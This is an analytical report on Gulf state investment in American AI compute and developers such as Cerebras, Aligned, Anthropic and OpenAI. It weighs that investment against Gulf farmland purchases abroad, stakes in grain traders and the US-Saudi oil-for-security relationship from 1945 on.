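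Cerebras and G42 changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. Cerebras said this removed the need for CFIUS to clear the purchase, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. On 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS.

Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that G42 had disappeared from Cerebras's investor list by December 2025, although it was still the company's biggest customer. Cerebras went public on 14 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026).

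Giving up votes is a smaller concession when a few shareholders hold nearly all of them. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that carried 20 votes each and was due to hold about 99.2% of the voting power after the listing. Buyers of ordinary shares, with one vote each, would also have had almost no influence.

Some non-voting shares, such as Cerebras's, can convert into voting shares. The AI developer Anthropic also has non-voting shares, but they generally convert only when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A regulator who wants a stake to stay passive therefore has to check who can convert it and when.

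The change also did not affect G42's main source of influence, its purchases. A customer that provides four-fifths of a company's revenue can press for lower prices, earlier deliveries or a different product by threatening to buy elsewhere. CFIUS reviews investments, not ordinary sales contracts. Export controls can stop particular chips from reaching the UAE, but they don't remove a supplier's dependence on an Emirati customer. New customers do more to reduce that dependence. In January 2026, Cerebras announced a deal worth more than $20 billion to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of compute.

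### What is public about MGX's rights

Aligned is the only large American holding that MGX and its partners own outright. Together, they can appoint directors and replace the managers whom they promised to leave independent. MGX is reportedly the largest shareholder, but it may need its partners' consent for major decisions. The buyers have not published the shareholders' agreement, which would show who appoints directors and who holds vetoes.

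MGX's rights as a minority investor in Vantage are even less clear. A board seat would probably give it little information about the computing at the Texas campus, because Oracle owns the chips. A director could learn about the lease, the construction schedule and the power supply, which help in judging how fast OpenAI can expand but would not show what OpenAI was training.

Anthropic's rules are public in more detail because the company has listed its shares. Its seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9%. That vote elects three of the seven directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

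MGX bought ordinary shares when Anthropic listed, so it has at least some votes. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's last private round, a $20 billion holding would be about 2% of the company. MGX could not outvote the founders even if every other ordinary shareholder voted with it. Unless a private contract gives it more rights, MGX cannot direct or stop any of Anthropic's computing.

OpenAI's structure also limits outside shareholders, because its October 2025 reorganisation gave its nonprofit foundation the right to appoint the company's board. MGX has announced no right to direct computing at OpenAI or SpaceX, and its formal power over the developers looks weak. But private investors often negotiate unpublished rights to information, so MGX may know more about the developers than an ordinary shareholder does.

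### How state funds have behaved elsewhere

Research shows that politics affects what sovereign wealth funds buy. In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), the economists Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied about 2,660 direct investments by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians in their governance were much more likely to invest at home, and they tended to buy into industries whose valuations then fell. Funds that used outside managers were less likely to invest at home, and the industries they bought into did better afterwards.

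MGX, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, has the kind of governance that the study associates with political choices. But the study found pressure to support the home economy, often at the expense of returns, and MGX's large American purchases don't seem to fit that pattern. They could still serve a goal at home if they help Abu Dhabi obtain chips.

April Knill, Bong-Soo Lee and Nathan Mauck found in *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment* (2012) that funds were more likely to invest in countries with which their own governments had weaker relations. Those relations affected where a fund invested more than how much it invested. They saw signs of non-financial motives in this, because an investor concerned only with risk and return would usually prefer friendly countries. MGX does not fit the pattern, since most of its known large deals are in the United States, the UAE's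 main defense partner.

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, compared about 1,000 purchases of listed shares by sovereign funds with roughly 6,000 by private financial investors. Share prices rose after both kinds of purchase were announced, but by about 2.7 percentage points less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. Over the next three years, sales growth and return on assets declined at the companies the sovereign funds had bought into.

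The gap was larger when funds took board seats, and when funds under strict government control bought bigger stakes. This suggests that shareholders expected political interference to cost them money, since a board seat should have reassured them if they feared only that state funds would be passive owners.

The three papers give reason to doubt that a state fund behaves like any other investor. They measured locations, prices and profits, so they don't establish that funds use their stakes to obtain technology or change a company's policies. Their samples also end before the current AI investments began. Bortolotti and his colleagues' results apply most directly to listed companies, whereas MGX made most of its investments in AI developers while those companies were private.

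### Influence without a vote

Anthropic's largest business partners have obtained power over the company through contracts rather than votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chip supplier Broadcom accepts interest-bearing notes in place of rent for its equipment, and the rate on new notes rises from 9% to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. These terms can affect how much compute Anthropic can afford and when. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

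A Gulf fund without such contracts may still have influence if the developer expects to need its money again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed this problem in a July 2025 message to staff that WIRED obtained. He told them that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The company had refused Saudi money in 2024, according to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025).

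Amodei's main reason was that advanced AI needed so much capital. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals without that money. He conceded that taking it would enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside". But he argued that a company could hardly operate if it had to ensure that no bad person ever benefited from its success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

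Amodei tried to separate money from control. Anthropic would accept purely financial investment, but he still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because authoritarian governments could use them for military power. He also warned that the implied promise of money in future rounds could give investors some "soft power" and make later requests harder to refuse. He proposed raising what the company could without conditions and refusing if investors asked for more.

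Anthropic's chief executive, whose company wanted the money, thus rejected the idea that a passive stake carries no influence. He was describing a risk rather than an actual demand, and no Gulf request to change Anthropic's policies has become public. But such influence would be hard to detect, because a company might avoid offending an investor without being asked.

Gulf funds invested again in later rounds. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic called the Qatari fund a "significant" investor in 2025. The news service Zawya reported that the fund also joined the company's next two private rounds. Each round had many other investors, which limited what any one of them could demand.

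Anthropic depends less on any one investor than it did in 2025, so a single fund's refusal to buy shares would matter less. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed to list its shares, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. Together that is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic may well raise money again, because its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, but it can now sell shares to the public.

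Abu Dhabi has repeatedly invested in OpenAI through MGX and also provides it with computing power through G42's Stargate UAE cluster. It could make either the money or the computing power harder for OpenAI to get, even without a board seat. OpenAI has bargaining power too, because G42 wants a leading AI developer as its tenant.

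## Whether supply owned abroad arrives in a crisis

Computing power owned abroad protects a state in a shortage only if the state can still use it. Gulf governments have faced the same problem with food since the 1970s. They tried farming abroad, then farming at home, and finally buying stakes in grain-trading companies, with very different results.

### Why food importers wanted land abroad

The UAE imports 90% of its food, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Limits of the UAE’s Push for Food Security*. In ordinary years this is manageable because oil exporters can outbid poorer countries for grain, but outbidding them doesn't help if the seller's government forbids the sale.

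Gulf governments had reasons to fear that food exporters would refuse to supply them. Eckart Woertz (2020), in *Wither the self-sufficiency illusion*, traces this fear to supply problems in the Second World War and to the 1960s and 1970s, when the United States used subsidised food exports for political leverage. The United States also threatened a food embargo in response to the Arab oil boycott. United Nations sanctions later badly damaged food supplies in neighbouring Iraq.

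Gulf states first looked to Sudan for farmland abroad because it had the Nile and plenty of land. In the 1970s, they planned to make it a breadbasket for the Arab world. By the 1980s the plan had collapsed amid political instability, badly designed projects and alleged corruption in President Nimeiri's government, as Woertz recounted in *Gulf Food Security* (2015).

Saudi Arabia then tried growing wheat at home. It spent almost a fifth of its oil revenue on the program and irrigated the fields with groundwater that rain does not replenish. By the 1990s the kingdom was the world's sixth-largest wheat exporter. Because the water could not last, the government phased out the crop between 2008 and 2016.

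Food prices surged in 2007 and 2008, and India, Vietnam, Pakistan, Egypt, Argentina, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine restricted food exports in 2008 to protect their own consumers, according to *Thirst for Distant Lands*, a 2009 study by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. India's ban on rice exports especially alarmed the Gulf states, which bought more than half their rice there (Nature Asia, *Gulf Cooperation Council food security*). Gulf importers could afford the higher prices, but they could not buy food that exporting governments had banned traders from shipping.

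Several governments concluded that they needed to own farms abroad. Saudi Arabia set up the King Abdullah Initiative for Saudi Agricultural Investment Abroad, which offered Saudi companies credit to farm in other countries.

### What a farm lease contained

IISD found that investors in the new wave of deals typically leased land for 50 to 99 years, often more than 10,000 hectares. Few of the contracts are public. One exception is the lease that Ethiopia's agriculture ministry signed in January 2010 with Saudi Star, a company owned by the Saudi billionaire Mohammed Al Amoudi.

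Saudi Star leased 10,000 hectares in Gambella, in western Ethiopia, for 50 years, according to OpenLandContracts' *Saudi Star Agricultural Development Plc, Lease, 2010* (2015). The rent was 30 birr per hectare a year, a little over two dollars at the time. Saber Farms, another investor in Ethiopia, agreed to pay 158 birr after a grace period, according to OpenLandContracts. IIED's *Report shows how secret land deals can fail to benefit African nations* describes a Sudanese contract with an even lower rent, less than a dollar per hectare.

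Saudi Star could also build dams, boreholes and irrigation systems with permits. This may have been the most valuable part of the deal for an investor from a desert country, since every ton of rice grown in Gambella saved the water needed to grow it at home. Ethiopia also granted exemptions from taxes and from import duties on equipment, and promised to guard the site against riots for free.

In return, Saudi Star had to develop 2,500 hectares in the first year. The government could raise the rent, take back undeveloped land, and end the lease with six months' notice for "justified good cause". An Ethiopian court would hear any dispute under Ethiopian law.

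OpenLandContracts' summary of the terms lists a right to take profits out of Ethiopia but no right to export the rice. That omission is surprising if the purpose was to feed Saudi Arabia. IISD presumed that most farm contracts of the period let investors export nearly everything they grew, though it had few contracts to check.

To secure crops grown abroad, the Saudi government's farm fund offered to lend companies up to 60% of a project's cost if they sent at least half the crop to the kingdom, according to *Saudi Arabia triples agriculture investments abroad*. But this condition bound only the Saudi borrower. The host government could still stop the shipment, and the company would then be unable to keep its promise to the fund.

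### How much of the land investors farmed

The figures behind early reports of a vast transfer of land came mostly from announcements. In the World Bank report *Rising Global Interest in Farmland*, Deininger, Lindsay, Norton and colleagues (2011) compared the announcements with what had actually happened. They started from news stories that the campaign group GRAIN had collected on a blog between October 2008 and August 2009.

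The stories described 464 projects but gave areas for only 203, totalling 56.6 million hectares, more than the area of France. Investors had begun farming in 21% of the projects, often on a smaller scale than planned. Almost 30% were still exploratory. The report's second chapter, *Is the Recent “Land Rush” Different*, adds that the gap between plans and farming was especially wide for investors from the Gulf, Libya, India and the United Kingdom.

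Pakistan was an extreme case. According to one account that IISD repeated, investors from the UAE had already acquired 800,000 acres there. World Bank researchers then made field trips to check the Pakistani projects on GRAIN's blog and found no evidence of any investment.

The researchers also collected official land records from 14 countries. These showed that domestic investors had received most of the recorded land in Sudan and about half in Ethiopia, although some of these investors may have been fronts for foreigners. Saudi investors had 19 approved projects in Sudan, covering 376,000 hectares. The Sudanese records did not show whether anyone had planted a crop.

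Land Matrix, a research project that tracks large land deals, uses a stricter definition than the World Bank's press count. According to its *Large-scale land acquisitions for carbon offsetting*, it includes only transfers of land rights by sale, lease or concession that cover at least 200 hectares and date from 2000 or later. It also separates the area investors want from the area in signed contracts. By 2020 it had recorded 1,865 agricultural deals, with 30 million hectares under contract. Between 9 million and 22 million hectares had yet to go into production.

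| Count | Deals included | Area | In production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deininger and colleagues, 2008–09 | Planned and agreed deals in news stories | 56.6 million hectares | 21% of projects |
| Land Matrix, second report, as Truthout relays it | Signed foreign farm deals | Over 26 million hectares | Nearly 75% of projects, on at least some land |
| Land Matrix, 2020 | Signed farm deals | 30 million hectares | 8 to 21 million hectares |

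Truthout's *Land Grab Update Mozambique Africa Still in the Crosshairs* presents the 75% as a sign that many surviving deals were coming into production. This does not contradict the World Bank's 21%, because Land Matrix counted signed contracts, did so several years later, and included projects that farmed only a small part of their land. The 2020 figures by area are more useful, and imply that investors were farming between a quarter and 70% of the land they held.

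Land Matrix (2025) counted 183 concluded carbon-offset deals, in which investors use land to earn tradable credits, covering about 8.8 million hectares. These newer totals provide no evidence about food supply.

The Gulf states' share of this was modest. They acquired just over two million hectares of farmland abroad between 2000 and 2022, about half a million of it in Sudan, according to MERIP's *Extractive Agribusinesses Guaranteeing Food Security in the Gulf* (2024), which draws on the Land Matrix database. In 2013 the director of the Saudi government's King Abdullah initiative said that it was targeting 35 countries but had no accurate information on whether Saudi farm investment abroad was growing or shrinking (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia to target agro-investments abroad*, 2013).

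### Whether the harvests went home

More than a decade after the Gulf states began investing in farms abroad, Woertz found no sign in the trade statistics that countries such as Sudan had become major suppliers, as they should have if the farms had fed the Gulf. Sudan supplied very little, and the Gulf states still bought the vast majority of their imported food from established exporters, including a growing share from Brazil and other tropical countries.

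Some food did reach Saudi Arabia. The Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *King Abdullah Initiative for Saudi agricultural investment abroad* (2009) records that in January 2009 King Abdullah received Al Amoudi and another investor to celebrate the first rice their projects had sent to the kingdom. That rice cannot have come from the Gambella lease, which Ethiopia signed a year later. Saudi Star planted its first commercial crop there only in the summer of 2013, according to The World's *In Ethiopia, a Saudi company leases land to grow and export rice* (2013). The company planned to export most of the crop and to expand twentyfold within ten years.

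Most projects failed for reasons that had little to do with border controls. Woertz lists poor infrastructure, a difficult business environment, inexperienced investors, resistance from people with customary rights to the land, and falling oil prices, which left Gulf states with less to spend. Ethiopia ended an Indian company's lease on 100,000 hectares, alleging that the company had made too little progress. The company threatened international arbitration under a treaty that may never have come into force, according to *How investment treaties protect 'land grab' deals*.

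The World Bank team's 19 case studies show the same pattern. Many of the projects were well behind schedule, even though the sample probably favors successes, because the researchers could visit only operating projects whose owners let them in. One maize farm in the Democratic Republic of Congo had planted only 2,000 of the 10,000 hectares it had received. It had planned to grow sugar but switched to maize because the province wanted to be self-sufficient in food.

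The Congolese farm shows how a host's food needs can redirect a harvest long before it reaches a port. In a real shortage, the host can go further and ban exports from every farm in the country. In 2008 the UAE, which had farmland interests in Pakistan, asked for a blanket exemption from Pakistani export restrictions. According to IISD, Pakistan offered exemptions only for special agricultural zones that did not yet exist. That October it lifted its restrictions on rice for all exporters.

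An investment treaty may give the investor a right to export. A host could answer that a food crisis is a matter of national security, which can override the other terms of most such treaties. IISD noted in 2009 that nobody had tested this argument. Even if an investor won, an arbitration panel would normally award money, probably years after the shortage had ended. That would not give a state what it wanted if it had bought the farm for fear that money would not buy food.

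When drought or a price spike spreads across world markets, the host and the investor tend to run short together, so the host is most likely to block exports in the years when the investor most needs the crop. In a good year the crop arrives, but the investor could then have bought the same grain on the open market.

The Gulf's record is weaker evidence on export bans than it appears, because few Gulf-owned farms produced enough for a ban to matter. It is firm evidence that a state can pay for an asset abroad and wait many years for it to produce anything.

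### From land to trading companies

Where Gulf states did spend heavily, they mostly avoided raw land. Woertz describes a move into established farming countries and companies that store, ship and process food. The Saudi state company SALIC, for example, joined the American grain trader Bunge to buy a majority of the privatised Canadian Wheat Board.

The later deals were larger. According to African Business' *Arid Saudi Arabia looks to Africa’s breadbaskets* (2026), SALIC bought 35.43% of Olam Agri, a Singapore-based trader, for $1.24 billion, then made a deal in February 2025 for another 44.6% at $1.78 billion, which takes its share to just over 80%. ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state holding company, agreed to buy an indirect 45% stake in Louis Dreyfus, one of the world's biggest grain merchants. ADQ announced that, as part of the deal, Louis Dreyfus signed a long-term agreement to sell farm commodities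 to the UAE.

A trader protects a food importer in a way that a farm cannot, because it buys in many countries and can look for grain elsewhere when one of them bans exports. It also has warehouses, ships, and staff who know which harvests are failing.

The protection has limits. A trader cannot ship grain out of a country that has closed its borders, and it would sit idle if every large exporter closed its borders at once. Owning shares in a trader also does not, by itself, oblige it to serve that owner first. Louis Dreyfus has other customers, and its other shareholders would object if it sold to Abu Dhabi at a loss. That is presumably why ADQ wanted a supply agreement as well as the shares.

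The COVID-19 pandemic was a mild test of this approach. Ukraine and Vietnam announced export quotas in 2020, but the Gulf's food supplies held up. According to Woertz, governments there had added storage, found more suppliers and simplified import rules. World food stocks were also higher than in 2008, so these preparations only partly explain why supplies held up.

Some countries have a better case than the Gulf states for producing their own food. India and China are too large to rely on imports, because other countries could not export enough to feed them, and poor countries may be unable to pay in a bad year. The Gulf states are small and rich, so they are well suited to buying both food and compute from many sellers.

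### How a host could stop computing output

A host country can act on the machines, the operator or the user, though it cannot hold back computing results at a port. It could order the operator to serve domestic customers first. American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 similarly, to put government orders for other goods ahead of private ones. The host could also forbid the operator from giving remote access to users in a particular country. Or it could cut the site's electricity, as grid managers may do with any large user when power runs short.

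A priority order is the closest match to a ban on grain exports, because the host would be keeping a scarce product for its own use. As with food, the host and the investor could run short at the same time. If AI became so valuable that every government and company wanted more of it at once, American developers and the American military would be bidding against Abu Dhabi for the same chips. The US government would then have a motive and an opportunity to put its own users first.

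A government could ban remote access over a diplomatic quarrel, or because it suspected the foreign user of passing its access on to a rival. An investor could watch chip prices and rents for signs that a priority order was coming, but these would not help predict an access ban.

A company can move inference to another data center, perhaps in another country, if it finds free capacity, whereas a crop is tied to its field. A state that only wants to keep using AI can therefore spread its risk across several hosts, much as a food importer spreads its purchases. A large training run is much harder to move, so a state that wants to train the most advanced models has fewer alternatives, and in a general shortage there may be no free capacity at all.

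A state can store grain until the next harvest, but it cannot store computing time, because any hour a chip sits idle is lost. It can, however, store a finished AI model, which is a file. A state with the right to copy a model, and enough chips at home to run it, can keep using the model after a host country cuts off access. This is the nearest thing in computing to a grain reserve, but the state would have only the AI it already had while its rivals trained better models.

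### Offtake rights and stakes in developers

To be useful in a shortage, an offtake right over compute would have to reserve a definite amount, put its holder ahead of other customers and let the holder choose what to run. It would also have to bind whoever controls the chips. At Aligned's sites the tenant usually controls them, so Abu Dhabi would need to contract with a tenant or become one.

None of the Gulf investors has announced an offtake right, which would reserve supply for it, in its overseas deals. Mistral holds the reservation at Fouju, but it is a French company using a French site, so the user and the machines are in the same country. The Gulf investors' private contracts might include an offtake right, but public information so far identifies them only as owners and shareholders.

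Even a well-written right would, like the Saudi farm loans, bind only a company, which the host government could still order to do something else. Only a promise from that government would address this weakness. The published terms of the UAE's 2025 agreement with Washington cover chips for use in Abu Dhabi and do not guarantee access to American data centers. The UAE seems to be relying on machines at home for its security of supply, as Saudi Arabia once relied on its own wheat. Just as growing that wheat depended on water that would run out, keeping the machines up to date will depend on new chips that only the United States can approve.

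Gulf stakes in AI developers seem similar in some ways to the later investments in grain traders. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses computing capacity at many sites and sells the results to customers around the world. If one site fails, the developer can shift work to others, which gives it some of a trader's resilience.

A grain trader's suppliers are spread across many countries, so no single government can stop all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, however, are all American companies, so one order from Washington could cut off a foreign customer wherever the servers were. A country that loses access to one developer can switch to another, but the same order may cover both if they are American. MGX's stakes in all three therefore do little to protect Abu Dhabi against the US government.

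The size of the stakes differs too. SALIC is taking four-fifths of Olam Agri and ADQ agreed to buy almost half of Louis Dreyfus, while MGX's holding in Anthropic is probably around 2%. A shareholder that small can expect a share of the profits but has no claim on the product. ADQ secured its claim on Louis Dreyfus's products through a separate supply agreement.

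## How oil was exchanged for protection, 1945 to 2019

Gulf states were short of soldiers as well as water. In the usual account of the oil-for-security deal, Saudi Arabia kept supplying oil to the United States and its allies, and in return American forces protected Saudi Arabia from its enemies.

On 14 February 1945, President Franklin Roosevelt met King Abdulaziz ibn Saud aboard the cruiser USS Quincy in the Suez Canal. The British navy had protected the kingdom for decades but was growing weaker, and the Americans wanted a reliable source of oil for the postwar recovery, according to Dembo's *Saudi Arabian Guests February 12-14, 1945*. Brookings' *Kings and Presidents* (2017) reports that photographs of the meeting hang in Saudi embassies and that the American ambassador's residence in Riyadh is named after the ship.

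The French historian Henry Laurens calls the Quincy Pact an urban legend in *Washington, Riyadh and the legend of the Quincy Pact* (2016). Some accounts describe it as a formal five-point contract that guaranteed the Saudi monarchy military protection in exchange for access to oil. It supposedly set oil concessions at 60 years, which would have made them due for renewal in 2005.

### What Roosevelt and Ibn Saud agreed

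William Eddy, the American minister to Saudi Arabia, and Yusuf Yassin, the Saudi deputy foreign minister, wrote up the conversation in English and Arabic. The king signed the Arabic text that day and Roosevelt signed the English text the next day, according to the introduction to Eddy and Yassin's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1945).

The U.S. State Department's *Roosevelt-Ibn Saud meeting (2-14-45)* (1945) has three parts. In the first, on Palestine, Roosevelt promised to "do nothing to assist the Jews against the Arabs". In the second, he offered Syria and Lebanon all possible support "short of the use of force" if France denied them independence. In the third, he recommended irrigation and tree planting. The full text does not mention oil or the defense of Saudi Arabia.

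Laurens compared the three published accounts of the meeting, from 1948, 1954 and 1969, and found no trace of a private understanding that the signed record might have omitted. He also explains that the two men had little need to discuss oil, because an American company had held a Saudi concession since 1933 and had found oil in 1938. The pressing American request in early 1945 was for an air base at Dhahran, on the Gulf coast, because the army expected to move millions of men from Europe to the war against Japan. Correspondence in the U.S. State Department's *Proposals by the United States for use of an air route* shows that the two governments had been discussing an airfield there since July 1944.

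Roosevelt's promise on Palestine was explicit and signed, but he limited it to his own policy as president because he could not control Congress or the press. He wrote to the king about Palestine again on 5 April, in *President Roosevelt to the King of Saudi Arabia* (1945), and died a week later. His successor, Harry Truman, did not keep the promise.

### The parts of the bargain

The exchange grew gradually after 1945 through separate arrangements, each with its own form and weakness. The two governments never combined them in a defense treaty.

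| Part | What it provided | Form | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt's promise, 1945 | No American help to the Jews against the Arabs | Signed memorandum | Nobody |
| Dhahran airfield, 1945–62 | American use of a base on Saudi soil | Agreements with end dates | The king, by refusing to renew |
| Truman's assurance, 1950 | American interest in Saudi independence and territory | Letter | Nobody |
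| Oil supply | Oil for the United States and its allies | Company concessions | No American official |
| Arms sales | Weapons, training and construction | Contracts | Washington, by stopping deliveries; Riyadh, by stopping payment |
| Treasury purchases, from 1974 | Saudi loans to Washington, in secret | Confidential arrangement | Riyadh, by selling or buying no more |
| Carter Doctrine, 1980 | Force against an outside power seizing the Gulf | Speech to Congress | Nobody |

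Washington most wanted oil and Riyadh most wanted military protection, but neither could enforce those parts of the deal. Truman told the king that any threat to the kingdom would concern the United States, which left Washington free to decide how to respond. When Egypt's intervention in Yemen's civil war spilled over the Saudi border in the 1960s, President John Kennedy sent a small detachment of fighter aircraft but did not go to war with Egypt.

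The United States agreed to more than $12.1 billion in military sales to Saudi Arabia between fiscal year 1950 and September 1976, according to *Perspectives on Military Sales to Saudi Arabia* (1977), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. More than two thirds of that, about $8.3 billion, dated from 1972 or later. The rise began before the 1973 oil embargo, which gave both governments more reason to continue it.

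Even with those weapons, Saudi Arabia could not defend itself independently. GAO noted that the kingdom was short of trained personnel, and American staff provided training and management. Because it relied on American parts and instructors, the kingdom could not easily have fought a war that the United States opposed.

### The embargo and the agreements of 1974

In October 1973, Arab oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia, stopped selling oil to the United States because it was arming Israel in the war with Egypt and Syria. Oil prices roughly quadrupled. If a bargain of oil for security existed, Saudi Arabia broke its side over a dispute unrelated to its own defense.

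Private Saudi assurances were no more reliable a guide to policy than American ones. In *Presidential Letter to King Faisal*, Henry Kissinger, then the White House's chief foreign-policy adviser, told the president that Prince Fahd had privately ruled out using oil as a political weapon. Meanwhile, the king was hinting in public that oil production might depend on American policy towards Israel.

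The United States responded to the embargo by withholding cooperation the Saudis wanted and then offering more of it. The U.S. State Department's *Saudi Arabia*, a collection of official papers, shows that when a Saudi minister asked for a visit from an American labor economist, Kissinger wrote on the request, "Only after embargo is lifted can we consider trip". In March 1974, the month the embargo ended, Kissinger told the U.S. ambassador to set up joint commissions with the kingdom quickly.

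The governments announced in April that they would cooperate more closely on economics and the supply of the kingdom's defense needs. This was probably the closest they came to putting the exchange in writing, but the announcement contained no promise to fight. The economic commission followed in June. GAO's *The U.S.-Saudi Arabian Joint Commission on Economic Cooperation* (1979) describes its purpose as bringing American goods and technology to Saudi Arabia and thereby returning some of the oil money to the United States. Its programs had cost $507 million by the end of 1981, and it had 290 American federal employees working full time by mid-1982, according to GAO (1982).

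American officials also talked about taking the oil by force. In an interview published in January 1975, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, referred to the possible use of force if exporters imposed another embargo. King Faisal asked President Gerald Ford to have Kissinger correct the statement. After a relative assassinated Faisal in March, Saudis feared an American intervention, according to a report from the American ambassador in the U.S. State Department's *Saudi Arabia*. In May the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, said the response to a new embargo might include "conceivably military measures".

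A state strong enough to defend an oil field is also strong enough to seize it, so Saudi Arabia could not get protection without accepting some risk of seizure. In 1975 it was buying weapons from a government whose ministers were discussing an attack on it.

### How oil money became American debt

Petrodollar recycling is the return of oil exporters' surplus income to the countries that buy oil, as loans, deposits or investments. A barrel of crude cost $1.80 in 1970 and $39 in 1980, according to Spiro's *The Hidden Hand of American Hegemony* (1999). Exporters could not spend the money as fast as it arrived. They held the surplus mostly in dollars and lent some of it to the US government by buying Treasury securities, which are tradable government debt.

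The political scientist David Spiro calls this a double loan to the United States. Americans could pay for oil with newly printed dollars and did not have to supply goods in return until the exporters spent them. Other countries had to earn dollars to buy oil, and the United States had a second loan for as long as the exporters saved those dollars too.

In July 1974, the US treasury secretary, William Simon, flew to Saudi Arabia to secure a larger share of the surplus. Treasury normally sold its debt at auctions where securities firms submitted sealed bids. Under the "add-on" arrangement that Simon negotiated, the Saudi central bank could buy extra securities outside the auction at the average price the bidders had paid. The bank agreed to offer them to Treasury first if it wanted to sell before they matured. Treasury expected to sell the bank about $2.5 billion of securities in the first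 six months.

The Saudis could make large purchases without disturbing the market, but they got no meaningful discount. They also got secrecy, which a Treasury memorandum called their essential condition. *The untold story behind Saudi Arabia's 41-year secret debt* (Wong, 2016) reports that King Faisal feared other Arabs would accuse him of financing Israel through Washington.

By late 1977, Saudi Arabia owned a fifth of the Treasury notes and bonds held by foreign central banks. At one point in 1978, an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York held 70% of Saudi assets in the United States. Kuwait, which also had a large surplus but no such arrangement, kept only about 5% of its reserves in Treasury securities.

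The comparison with Kuwait suggests that American persuasion worked, but it doesn't prove it, because the Saudi finance minister was a cautious investor and US government debt was the safest asset available in such quantities. Spiro's figures for the whole period are also rough. He estimates that Saudi Arabia accumulated more than $200 billion between 1973 and 1982 and placed about 30% of it with the US government. That would be about $60 billion, which is more than the total implied by his separate estimate for all the oil exporters.

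It is harder to establish whether the Saudis were also paying for protection. Wong describes the basic deal as one in which the United States bought Saudi oil and provided military aid and equipment, and the Saudis bought Treasury debt in return. A former American ambassador told Spiro that the United States had explicitly offered "to provide a security umbrella for the Gulf". Spiro considers this possible but unproven. Such an offer would have had to stay secret and informal, because a formal one would have needed approval from Congress. A later president could also have easily ignored a secret pledge.

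Saudi money bought some influence. The Treasury hid Saudi holdings in a combined figure for oil exporters for 41 years and resisted congressional committees' requests for the Saudi figures. In 1979, Saudi officials warned that they would move their funds elsewhere if Washington published the data. Washington also reluctantly accepted a larger Saudi role at the International Monetary Fund, in a deal that helped preserve the dollar's position as the world's main reserve currency.

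Saudi Arabia's dollar investments partly limited its leverage on larger questions. The dollars that oil exporters held lost about 40% of their purchasing power between December 1977 and September 1978. Saudi Arabia could have pressed for oil prices in other currencies, but roughly 83% of its investments were in dollars, and a run on the dollar would have destroyed its own savings. Its investments also did not secure the Arab-Israeli settlement that its leaders kept asking for.

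The same weakness showed in 2016, when Congress considered a bill to let American courts hear claims against Saudi Arabia over the September 11 attacks. Riyadh warned that it might sell up to $750 billion of American assets. Its published Treasury holdings were only $116.8 billion, according to Fortune (2016), although it may have held more through other countries. Its total foreign reserves were $587 billion. Congress overrode President Barack Obama's veto of the bill that September, and no mass sale followed.

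Treasury securities are among the easiest assets to sell, while a stake in a data-center company like Aligned takes months to sell and requires finding a buyer. A threat to sell such a stake is therefore even weaker than a threat to sell Treasuries. The stake's owner would have to gain influence by offering further investment, as Saudi Arabia largely did in the 1970s.

That source of influence can run out. The surpluses from the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 were gone by the late 1980s or early 1990s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Petrodollars*. If the United States had been protecting Saudi Arabia in return for loans, its protection should have weakened at about that time, but it sent half a million troops instead.

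### The Carter Doctrine and three tests

In 1979, a revolution overthrew the shah of Iran, Washington's main partner in the Gulf, and late that year Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. In January 1980, President Jimmy Carter told Congress that the United States would use any means necessary, including military force, to repel an outside power that tried to take control of the Persian Gulf region.

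The statement became known as the Carter Doctrine. Carter was warning Moscow, not making a contract with Riyadh, and he asked for no oil or money in return. The doctrine did not clearly cover an attack by a neighbor or a revolution at home. President Ronald Reagan went further in 1981, when he said the United States would not let Saudi Arabia become another Iran. Later presidents repeatedly reaffirmed the commitment to Gulf oil, according to Jadaliyya.

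The first large test came during the Iran-Iraq War, when Iran attacked ships serving Kuwait, which was helping to finance Iraq. Kuwait asked both Moscow and Washington to protect its tankers. The Soviet Union agreed to charter three of its own tankers to Kuwait. The United States then put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, and its warships began escorting them in July 1987.

The change of flag gave the US Navy a legal reason to defend Kuwaiti-owned tankers, but other neutral ships did not at first have the same protection. A mine damaged one of the tankers in the first convoy. American and Iranian forces fought at sea in April 1988, and in July an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The escorts continued until after the war ended that summer.

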